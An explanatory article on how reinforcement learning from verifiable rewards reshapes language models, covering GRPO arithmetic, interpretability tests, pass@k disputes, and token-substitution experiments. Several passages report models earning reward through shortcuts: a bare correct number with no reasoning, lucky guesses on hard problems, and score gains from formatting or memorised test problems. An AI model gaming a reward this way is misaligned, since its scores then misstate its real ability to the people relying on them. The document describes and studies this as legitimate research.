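# How reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards changes the inside of a language model

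## What the training does, and what counts as a strengthened, suppressed or new mechanism

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program check each of its answers and using the result as the reward. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known result or run code against tests. They start with a model that has already learned to write from an enormous body of text, and the training often raises its scores a great deal. But the reward carries very little information, because it records only whether an answer passed and gives no example of how to reach a correct one. A higher score therefore doesn't show what changed inside the model. The training may have made the model rely more on methods it had already learned from human writing, or it may have created new mechanisms. The difference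 affects how much of what researchers know about the earlier model still holds for the later one.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

In pretraining, the first stage, a program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its computations) to make the actual next token a little more probable. Much of this text shows people working through problems, such as textbook solutions, forum arguments, and code with its bugs pointed out. A model that predicts this text well learns many ways of tackling a problem, good and bad, along with the traits of the characters who write that way.

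Many developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers, and sometimes train it further on human preferences. RLVR can begin before or after those stages. In a before-and-after comparison, the base model is the model as it was when RLVR began, so it may be purely pretrained or may already have learned to follow instructions.

During RLVR, the model generates its own training material. It receives a problem, and software samples an answer token by token from the model's probabilities. One complete answer, including the reasoning, is called a rollout. Because the sampling is random, rollouts for the same problem differ, sometimes in a word and sometimes in the whole approach. A program called the verifier then scores each rollout, in the simplest case as 1 or 0. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the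 usual checks: matching the final answer against a reference, executing the code, and testing a constraint such as a required format.

### One update, step by step

The common algorithm for turning these scores into changes of the weights is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model's probabilities over what to write. For one problem, GRPO samples a group of G rollouts, the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

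Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the group has 8 rollouts and 2 of them are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Mroueh gives the general form for 0/1 rewards, in which correct answers get √((1−p)/p) and wrong ones get −√(p/(1−p)), where p is the success rate. The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value, so if 6 of the 8 rollouts had been correct, each correct one would have gotten +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

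The algorithm then changes the weights so as to increase this objective:

J = average over rollouts and tokens of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A) − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

ρ is the probability of a token under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. It starts at 1. Training raises J by making the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable. The clipping removes the incentive to move ρ beyond 1 ± ε in the direction the advantage favours, which limits how far a single batch moves the model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, usually an earlier copy of the same model.

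Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training can strengthen something that accompanied a correct answer without helping to produce it. In a case study with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines correct solutions that contain broken code before the answer. GRPO raises the probability of the whole sequence, including the broken code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a geometry problem for which a model printed the number 40 with no reasoning and earned the full reward because 40 was right.

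If all 8 rollouts are right, or all 8 wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The checked answers then contribute nothing to the update, and only the KL term remains, which pulls the model back towards the reference. This happens more often when problems are very easy or very hard. A group of 8 has a mix of right and wrong answers about 90% of the time if the model solves the problem in a quarter of its attempts, but only about 8% of the time if it solves it in one of a hundred. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* trained Qwen2.5-Math models of two sizes separately on easy, medium and hard problems and, consistent with this, found the largest gains from medium problems and the smallest from hard ones. Hard problems also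 made the model worse in some runs, because the rare rollout that passed was often a lucky shortcut like the bare 40.

### Where the method came from

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about the same size as the model, to estimate the model's average reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, which saves a good deal of memory. The original version sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model, a trained neural network, rather than a verifier.

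The name RLVR came later that year, when Lambert and colleagues described the training of the Tülu 3 models in *Tulu 3* (2024). They started with a model that had already been through SFT and preference training, then trained it with PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following, using a checking function in place of the reward model. They acknowledged earlier work that trained models on their own correct solutions or on feedback from running code.

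The method spread after the company DeepSeek-AI published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which combined GRPO with rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format. Its cleanest experiment is R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining into reinforcement learning without SFT, so internal differences between R1-Zero and its pretrained base come from reinforcement learning. Over 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, R1-Zero's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The better-known R1 also went through two rounds of SFT and, near the end, training with reward models for helpfulness and safety, so its differences from the same base may come from any of several stages. DeepSeek-AI also released smaller distilled models, which learned by imitating the large model's output, and differences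 found in those may come from imitation.

### Why training mostly strengthens what the model already samples

An invented example shows how the algorithm shifts a model's choices. The model has three strategies for a type of problem: it can guess, work through the steps, or work through the steps and then check the result by substitution. It picks one using a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities that sum to 1.

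When the model samples a strategy with advantage A, one gradient step raises that strategy's logit in proportion to (1 − p)A, where p is its current probability, and lowers the logit of every other strategy in proportion to that strategy's own probability times A. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives these two rules and notes that the changes always sum to zero. Averaging over everything the model might sample gives the expected push on strategy i:

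pushᵢ = pᵢ × (rᵢ − mean reward)

where rᵢ is the strategy's success rate. The probability pᵢ stands in front because the model learns about a strategy only on the occasions when it uses it. With the following numbers the mean reward is 0.26:

| Strategy | Probability | Success rate | Success rate minus mean | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.900 | 0.2 | −0.06 | −0.054 |
| Work through | 0.099 | 0.8 | +0.54 | +0.053 |
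| Work through and check | 0.001 | 1.0 | +0.74 | +0.0007 |

Checking is the best strategy and has the largest advantage, yet it gets only about one seventieth of the push that plain working gets. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies all three pushes by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.) Guessing becomes less likely, even though it was by far the most common strategy. Training mainly strengthens strategies that score above average and already appear often enough in the samples.

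In practice, the rare strategy fares worse than the averages suggest, because training uses finite samples. A strategy with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in only about 1.6% of groups of 16. In the other groups, it gets no direct credit and gains only a tiny amount when training penalises guessing. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when a GRPO update penalises a sampled token, the alternatives gain probability in proportion to their current probabilities. Here, plain working would gain 99 times as much probability as checking.

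By the same formula, if two strategies have the same success rate and one is twice as common, the common one gets twice the push. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) build on this in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* to argue that ordinary reward maximization must end with nearly all the probability on very few outcomes. In one of their experiments, GRPO settled on a single destination in a simple grid world that had several equally rewarding ones. Their argument for exponential collapse is strongest while the advantages don't shrink. As failures disappear, the mean reward approaches the reward of the surviving strategies and the push fades, so how far the narrowing goes in a run of ordinary length has to be measured.

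Mroueh instead solves for the ideal end point of each round under a KL penalty. There, an answer's new probability equals its probability under the reference model multiplied by one factor if the answer is correct and another if it is wrong, so all correct answers to a problem keep their old proportions to one another. The two analyses differ on diversity because the other one idealises gradient steps, while Mroueh's assumes a perfectly solved optimization. In both, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In practice, the penalty may tie a model only weakly to its base. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

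The toy leaves out three things, and each lets training do more than the arithmetic suggests. The most basic is that a language model uses one set of weights for all problems, rather than a separate table of strategies for each. R1-Zero's run went through its questions only 1.6 times, so most of its improvement on any one question must have come from practice on others. A model that rarely checks its work on hard geometry may often do so on easy arithmetic, be rewarded for it there, and then check more on geometry too. Training that suppresses a habit on some problems can also suppress it on others.

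Training can also strengthen the parts of a strategy separately. Suppose that "work through and check" takes three independent moves, each with a probability of 0.1, so that the probability of all three together is 0.001. Each move can earn rewards in rollouts that lack the other two. If training raises each move's probability fivefold, to 0.5, the probability of the full combination rises 125-fold, to 0.125. Someone who measured only the full combination would report a new ability, because it was so rare before training.

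The effect of training also depends on the length of the run. Yao and colleagues simulated a three-way choice similar to the one above and found two stages. Early on, the familiar good action became more likely, while the probability of the rare best action hardly changed. Later, the familiar action's probability neared its maximum, the mean reward approached that action's reward, and the best action, when sampled, began to take probability from it. In the table's example, this shift comes when guessing has become less than a third as likely as checking, because only then does the reward for plain working fall below the average. Their derivation treats an answer as a single choice and omits clipping and the KL penalty, so it shows that such a shift is possible but gives little indication of when a real run would reach it. The rare action also has to remain likely enough to be sampled until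 then. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that standard GRPO steadily removed the low-probability uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often open a new line of reasoning, and left the uses that were already likely.

Pass@k is a standard measure for telling whether training makes a model succeed more often or for the first time. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, evaluators draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the earlier group with 2 correct answers out of 8, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. A large k can reveal abilities that rarely appear in a single answer. Researchers disagree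 about whether pass@k results show that RLVR adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable.

### Tools for looking inside

Researchers cannot tell what happened to a mechanism from the model's answers alone, because different computations can produce the same answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains the terms researchers use for the inside of a transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models.

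A transformer processes text in layers. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Two kinds of component make these additions. Attention heads mainly move information between positions, for instance from a quantity named early in a problem to the position where the model uses it. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) mainly transform the information at a single position. The numbers these components produce while the model runs are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

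Single units in the network are hard to read, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are usually directions in the space of activations that correspond to a recognisable property, such as "this text is in French" or "the last step contained a mistake". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that finds candidates. It takes an activation h and computes a much longer list z, almost all zeros, from which it must rebuild h:

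z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), and then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ helps keep most entries of z at zero. Each nonzero entry marks an active feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. SAE training uses no feature labels, so a person or another model has to label each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it.

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that carry out a computation together. A standard example is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern. When a first name that appeared earlier with a surname appears again, the heads find the earlier occurrence and copy the surname.

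Researchers test whether a feature or head affects the model's behaviour by intervening on it. In ablation, they remove it, for example by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and see what stops working. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the activations and see what behaviour results. These interventions are needed because a feature can be active without affecting behaviour. For example, a feature that is active whenever the model corrects itself may cause the correction or only reflect that one is under way.

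### Four outcomes and the test for each

With these tools, a researcher can sort a change into one of four kinds. The researcher has to run both models on the same text, because a model often writes much longer answers with more checking after RLVR. Any feature related to checking will be more active on such text, even if the mechanism behind it has not changed.

A mechanism is *strengthened* if it worked in the base model and the RL model uses it more. Ablating it in the base model should weaken some behaviour, showing that it already had an effect there. On the same text, it should be more active in the RL model or have a larger effect at the same level of activity. Ablating it in the RL model should also remove part of the improvement. This last test rules out features that grew only because GRPO credits every token of a successful rollout. A further check is to steer the base model along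 the same feature and see whether some of the gain appears without training.

A mechanism is *suppressed* if it worked in the base model and the RL model uses it less. The first sign is lower activity on the same text. A better test is to steer the RL model along the old feature. If the old behaviour comes back, the mechanism is intact but unused, and a different prompt or a little more training might reactivate it. If nothing happens, the training may have damaged the mechanism or cut it off from the components that used its output, which is a stronger finding. A suppressed mechanism may still be a good one, since the push formula can suppress a method that works well but was less common than its rival.

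A *repurposed* representation exists in both models but has acquired a new trigger or a new effect in the RL model. For example, a feature that responds to doubt in ordinary prose in the base model might, in the RL model, also fire after a long calculation and make the model go back over it. To establish this, a researcher has to show that the feature's direction is the same in both models, and that the texts that activate it, or the outputs it causes under steering, have changed. The use may only appear new if someone named the feature from novels and news articles without testing it on mathematics, where the base model might already have used it this way.

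A *new* mechanism is causally active in the RL model and has no working counterpart in the base model. Researchers can establish that it is causally active in the standard way, by ablating it and showing that a behaviour disappears. It is much harder to show that the base model has no counterpart, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

One reason is that a direction controlling some behaviour may be only one of several representations of the same concept, as Barez and colleagues point out. In their example, a single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, yet other structures involved in refusal may remain undiscovered. A search for one particular direction can therefore miss a counterpart in another layer or in another form. An SAE can miss it too, since it recovers only the features it learned in training.

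Sampling has the same weakness. If the base model shows a behaviour once in 1,000 attempts, 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and even 1,000 samples will miss it more than a third of the time. A mechanism can also go unused because no prompt in the test set calls for it. The strength of a claim that a mechanism is new therefore depends largely on how the base model was searched: how many samples the search used, which prompts and layers it covered, whether it included steering, and whether it could find a mechanism of similar size already known to be there.

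Whether a mechanism counts as new also depends on the level of description. In the example of the three moves, each move existed before training, but the reliable combination did not. A circuit that links old features in a way the base model never used can count as new, provided that the connection itself passes the test. A report that says only that the circuit is new, or only that its features are old, will mislead.

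## Checking what improved in the answers

RLVR can raise a model's benchmark score without doing much to improve its reasoning. The RL model may write its answer where the grading program checks for it, finish before it reaches a length limit, or recall an answer from its training data. Each of these would leave a different trace inside the model, so an investigator who studies features and circuits before identifying what improved may explain the wrong thing. Identifying what improved requires only the models from before and after RLVR, a grader, and enough computing time to sample many answers.

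### Format and grading

A mathematics grader usually reads the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box at the end, which a purely pretrained model often leaves empty. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, with GRPO and no SFT. During the run, the share of rollouts without a valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%, while training accuracy rose from 7% to about 50%. An answer the grader can't read earns no reward even if the reasoning is good, so part of that rise probably came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format.

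An investigator can measure this part by grading every answer twice, once by the strict rule and once with a judge that accepts the right result in any form. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the Qwen-Math models' scores can also shift substantially with the format of the prompt, for instance when it omits the usual instruction to put the answer in a box. If the base model scores badly because of its prompt, RLVR will seem to have taught it more than it did.

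Format matters less when the base model has already learned to present answers. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from, which already wrote long reasoning before answering. A lenient judge accepted 3–6% of the answers that the strict grader had rejected for the smallest models, and 10–17% for models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. But the lenient judge also raised the base models' scores, and the average gain from RL in accuracy on finished answers shrank by only about 8%.

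### The token limit

Every evaluation cuts an answer off after some number of tokens, and an unfinished answer scores zero. RLVR runs have such a limit as well, so a model can earn more reward just by learning to fit its answers inside it. Yang separates this effect from the rest. For a limit of B tokens:

pass@1(B) = share of answers that finish × accuracy of the finished answers

A change in the score then splits exactly into two parts:

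finishing = (change in the share that finish) × (RL model's accuracy on finished answers)

reliability = (base model's share that finish) × (change in accuracy on finished answers)

Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. The RL model finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Finishing accounts for 0.3 × 0.55 = 16.5 points of the gain, and reliability for only 0.6 × 0.05 = 3 points. (The split depends a little on the order of the calculation, because part of the gain comes from both changes together. The formulas give that part to finishing.)

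Yang sampled eight answers per problem from every model on physics problems and on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in score, counting losses as well as gains. The base models mostly caught up when they were allowed more tokens. On the problems where an RL model finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token limit, the RL models scored 0.68 and the base models 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 0.80. On problems chosen the same way at the 8,000-token limit, the base models rose from 0.38 to 0.59, still short of the RL models' 0.65.

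A short token limit can also make RL training look harmful. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B started from a model that gives short answers, and RL made its answers longer. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the share of answers that finished fell from 98% before RL to 65% after it. Yang therefore recommends comparing the two models at or above the limit used in the RL training.

For 16 of the 20 RL models, the base already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the training limit, yet RL still improved the answers. In these models, greater reliability added 3.2 percentage points on average, and finishing more answers added 0.2. Reliability rose in all 16, and it still rose when Yang counted only problems that both the base and the RL model nearly always finished. The bases of the other four often ran out of tokens. For those four, finishing more answers added 7.8 points and reliability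 only 0.2, although reliability's contribution rises to 2.1 on problems both models finish. An investigator studying one of those four would do well to look first for what makes the model stop reasoning and answer.

### Many attempts at the same problem

A model can also improve by succeeding more often on problems it could already solve. The usual test is to compare the base and RL models' pass@k at k = 1 and at a large k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for several model families and sizes in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, which includes many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version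 at k = 128.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@128, as a made-up example with two problems shows. The base model solves each problem in 5% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 5%. With 128 attempts at each problem, it almost certainly solves both, so its pass@128 is close to 100%. After training, the RL model solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@128 has fallen to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern during one of their training runs, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

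They concluded that current RLVR makes existing reasoning easier to sample and adds no fundamentally new reasoning. As further support, they found that each base model also solved nearly all the problems its RL-trained version solved. A distilled model outperformed its base model at every k they tested, which suggests that imitating a stronger model can add solutions that RLVR does not.

They also tested whether the base model could have written the RL model's answers, using perplexity:

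perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(tokenₜ | earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens and P is the probability the base model gives each one. Perplexity has a minimum of 1, and a low value means that the base model gives the text's tokens high probability on average. The RL model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison covered only two problems and perplexity averages over every token. If the base model gives 960 tokens of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.95 and the other 40 a probability of 0.05, the answer's perplexity is about 1.18, although the base model would almost never produce all 40 of those unlikely tokens. If RLVR works by changing a small number of token choices, perplexity is a poor way to detect the change.

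A more direct objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. They compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with an RL model trained from it. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the RL model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and another easier set, and there was none on Minerva.

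Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and p the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the expected advantages are:

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

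With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.44, so correct reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed reasoning about −0.36. Training favours correct reasoning on average as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does (α > β), even though no program checks the reasoning. This condition can fail, for example when a bias from pretraining happens to give the right answer. The result doesn't show that the correct reasoning is new, because correct reasoning must already appear among the rollouts. This fits the idea that RLVR strengthens what the model samples.

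Yue and colleagues had already checked whether the base model was guessing by reading its reasoning on the hardest solvable problems, those with an accuracy above zero but below 5%. On the grade-school set GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 solved problems had at least one correct line of reasoning. On AIME 2024 it was 5 of 6, after they set aside an ambiguous case with skipped steps. Wen and colleagues covered far more answers, but used an 8-billion-parameter language model as the judge. They ran it several times on each answer and checked some of its verdicts by hand. The judge was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and had to reject incomplete reasoning, so it may mark down a base model that skips steps. The hand check by Yue and colleagues covers too few problems to settle how often the base model guesses.

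Code should help, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in code. The crossover is common but not universal. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Wen and colleagues cite, reports gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024 and a lasting gap on a coding benchmark.

Yang studied the same question in models that already reason at length, measuring how many problems an RL model solves that its base doesn't. With eight attempts per problem, some apparently new solutions are luck, since a model with a 10% success rate on a problem fails all eight attempts 43% of the time. Yang's measure, called reach, is the RL model's score on problems where the base finished all eight answers and got them all wrong, minus the base's score on problems where the RL model did the same. On four sets of physics and mathematics problems,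 reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points.

Yang checked 121 physics problems that only the RL model had solved at a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and found that only 3 of these differences rested on real physics. With 56 more attempts, the base model solved 87 of the problems. Another 22 were no longer solved only by the RL model when Yang sampled both models again, and in the other 9 the models' answers differed only in form.

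Yang also examined problems that the base model solved sometimes and the RL model solved more often. One language model, without being told which model wrote each answer, identified the step that separated a right answer from a wrong one. A second language model then searched for that step in the base model's other answers and found it for all 26 problems. On 17 of them, the base model's wrong answers also contained the step but didn't carry it through. This suggests that RL made an existing method more dependable, though no human checked this search.

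Reach is low partly because of how it is defined. If the base model never got a problem right but left even one of its eight answers unfinished, Yang counts the RL model's success as changed behaviour. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain where the token limit was generous and about a third where it was tight. When the base models were given 64,000 tokens, they solved only some of the problems in this group that the RL models got right: 8% where the original limit was generous and 44% where it was tight. Counting the whole group as unsolved by the base model would raise reach above two points only for ProRL v2, which had an unusually long training run and would reach 6.7 points.

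In Yang's own small training experiment, repeatedly training an 8-billion-parameter model on 60 hard physics problems raised its success on them from 10% to 28% but didn't improve its results on the other hard problems. Prompt hints that supplied the missing physics raised how often the model stated the right physical setup during training from 55% to 92%. On new problems, though, the gain over plain RL was one point, within the margin of error. The experiment used at most 60 updates and mostly one run per method, so it is weak evidence about large-scale training. Still, a model can improve much more on the problems it trained on than on new ones, so an investigator should measure both.

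### A second model family and fresh problems

An experiment with useless rewards gave the strongest reason to repeat a result on another family of models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had nothing to do with whether an answer was right. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Rewards for format alone, and even for wrong answers, also helped some Qwen models. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

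One proposed explanation for why random rewards can train a model is GRPO's clipping. Without it, random rewards should raise and lower each token's probability equally on average. With ε = 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. The lower limit removes the incentive to push it below 0.72. A token at 0.01, however, has reachable limits on both sides, at 0.012 and 0.008. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well for it.

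Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the useless rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Test scores alone can't confirm this claim about internal mechanisms.

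Neither explanation accounts for all the results. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work that found the clipping effect too small to carry a signal and saw gains in some models outside the Qwen family. It treats the question as open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to OLMo-2 models. Two starting models changed by different amounts even when they trained on identical rollouts and rewards. In another test, the prompts were strings of random tokens, and adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the outcome. So the starting model and the prompt can determine the result even when the reward carries no information.

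An investigator who can do a second training run can use random rewards as a control. If a feature grows equally in both runs, the verifier's judgement of the answers can't have caused the growth. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 7.7 points higher on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards than with random ones. Without a second run, the investigator can at least test the model on problems published after its base model's training data ended, and check whether a model from another family shows the same gain.

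### Borrowing the RL model's tokens

These checks show which gain is real, but they don't show where in an answer it arises. Zhang and colleagues looked for the place by changing how the base model writes, one step at a time. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. RLVR had raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.00% to 19.32% at pass@1. The gain was largest on AIME 2025, the newest of the four years, which makes memorised problems an unlikely main cause. For each change they computed the share of the gain it recovered:

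recovery = (score with the change − base score) / (RL score − base score)

They first tested the idea that RLVR only sharpens the base model's preferences. Power sampling, which Karan and Du (2025) proposed in *Reasoning with Sampling*, does this without training. It raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, here 4, and rescales, so two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would end up at about 0.84 and 0.16. On MATH-500 this recovered 17.7% of the gain from RLVR. On AIME it brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling or over always taking the most probable token. The sampler had trouble with long answers, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Sharpening didn't explain the gain from RLVR with the settings they tried, though other settings or a higher token limit might do better.

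The next experiment generated answers with a hybrid of the two models. At each step, it compared the models' most probable next tokens given the text so far. It used the RL model's token where the two differed, which was at about 4% of positions, and otherwise sampled from the base model as usual. The hybrid scored 18.44%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain, though the 95% interval is wide, from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the recovery was 106.6% for this pair, 88.6% for a larger Qwen3 pair and 86.5% for a Llama pair, so the result isn't limited to one model family.

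All 1,920 hybrid answers started with the same borrowed token, "Alright". The RL model often began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and let it write the rest without borrowing any more tokens.

| What wrote the answer | pass@1 | Share of the RL gain | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% | 30.00% |
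| Base model, forced to begin "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% | 35.00% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% | 36.67% |
| Hybrid, with the RL model's token wherever they disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% | 43.33% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 100% | 40.00% |

A single word with no mathematical content recovered 35% of the gain. It may lead the base model into the kind of text in which someone patiently works through a problem. Part of the effect may also come from correcting the format. In 43% of the hybrid answers, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was often about to continue the prompt's layout instead of starting a solution. Forcing other ordinary opening words would help distinguish between these explanations.

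The later choices mattered more, adding another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain, when the opening was the same. Most of this came from which tokens the RL model chose, since having the base model pick its most likely token at uncertain moments added only 1.5 points (third row of the table).

Zhang and colleagues also failed to get the same benefit by inserting words typical of the RL model. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When they forced the base model to write "Wait" where the RL model tends to, the score fell to 4.48%. When they instead inserted the word whenever it was among the five most likely tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. They also classified the replacements in 38 correct hybrid answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three quarters were ordinary changes of wording,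 and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or other reflective words.

The hybrid's results also bear on the pass@k dispute. At k = 256, the base and RL models solved nearly the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The hybrid solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL model was 6.1 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 11.0, but its lead over the base model could still be chance. Picking one of the two models at random for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same pass@1 as the hybrid, reached only 61.45%. The hybrid kept most of the RL model's accuracy and more of the base model's variety, so the RL model's better choices don't require its loss of variety. These results don't show that the hybrid found reasoning the base model could never produce. The hybrid had solved eight problems that neither model solved in 16 attempts each. When Zhang and colleagues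 drew 256 samples on those problems, the hybrid's success rate fell from 9.4% to 3.6%, because selecting problems that only the hybrid had solved favored those where it had been lucky.

### Why a few tokens can change a whole answer

A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, including its own output. One different word can therefore change all the text that follows, even if the base model generates all of that text. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in answer length. The hybrid's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, compared with about 3,250 for the base model alone and about 6,500 for the RL model.

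For example, one AIME 2025 problem asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. These add up to 118, but both families include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The base model failed all 16 attempts. In one hybrid answer, the text had reached the sum of 118, and the base model's top choice for the next token would have started a new heading. The RL model's token was "Wait", and the text after it checked for overlap and reached the correct answer. The base model wrote most of that check, so it was able to do the check but hadn't started it. Inserting "Wait" doesn't always help. In a geometry problem, the text after the inserted "Wait" raised doubts about a false assumption, but the answer still relied on it.

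Sparse changes in the text can also add up to a large change in what the model does over a long answer. Suppose a solution has 20 points where the model can go wrong. If it chooses well 89% of the time at each, it gets through all of them about 10% of the time. At 92%, it gets through about 19% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real errors aren't independent, but an improvement of a few percentage points at each choice would be enough to produce a gain like the one on AIME. Even at 4% of the text, an average hybrid answer contained about 250 borrowed tokens.

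The borrowed tokens tend to fall where the base model is unsure. Researchers measure this uncertainty with entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, which is near zero when one token is almost certain and higher when several are plausible. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that a minority of high-entropy tokens drives the benefit of RLVR. Their method updates the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar substitution experiment in *Sparse but Critical*. They chose positions by how far the two models' probabilities diverge, and also recovered most of the RL model's accuracy.

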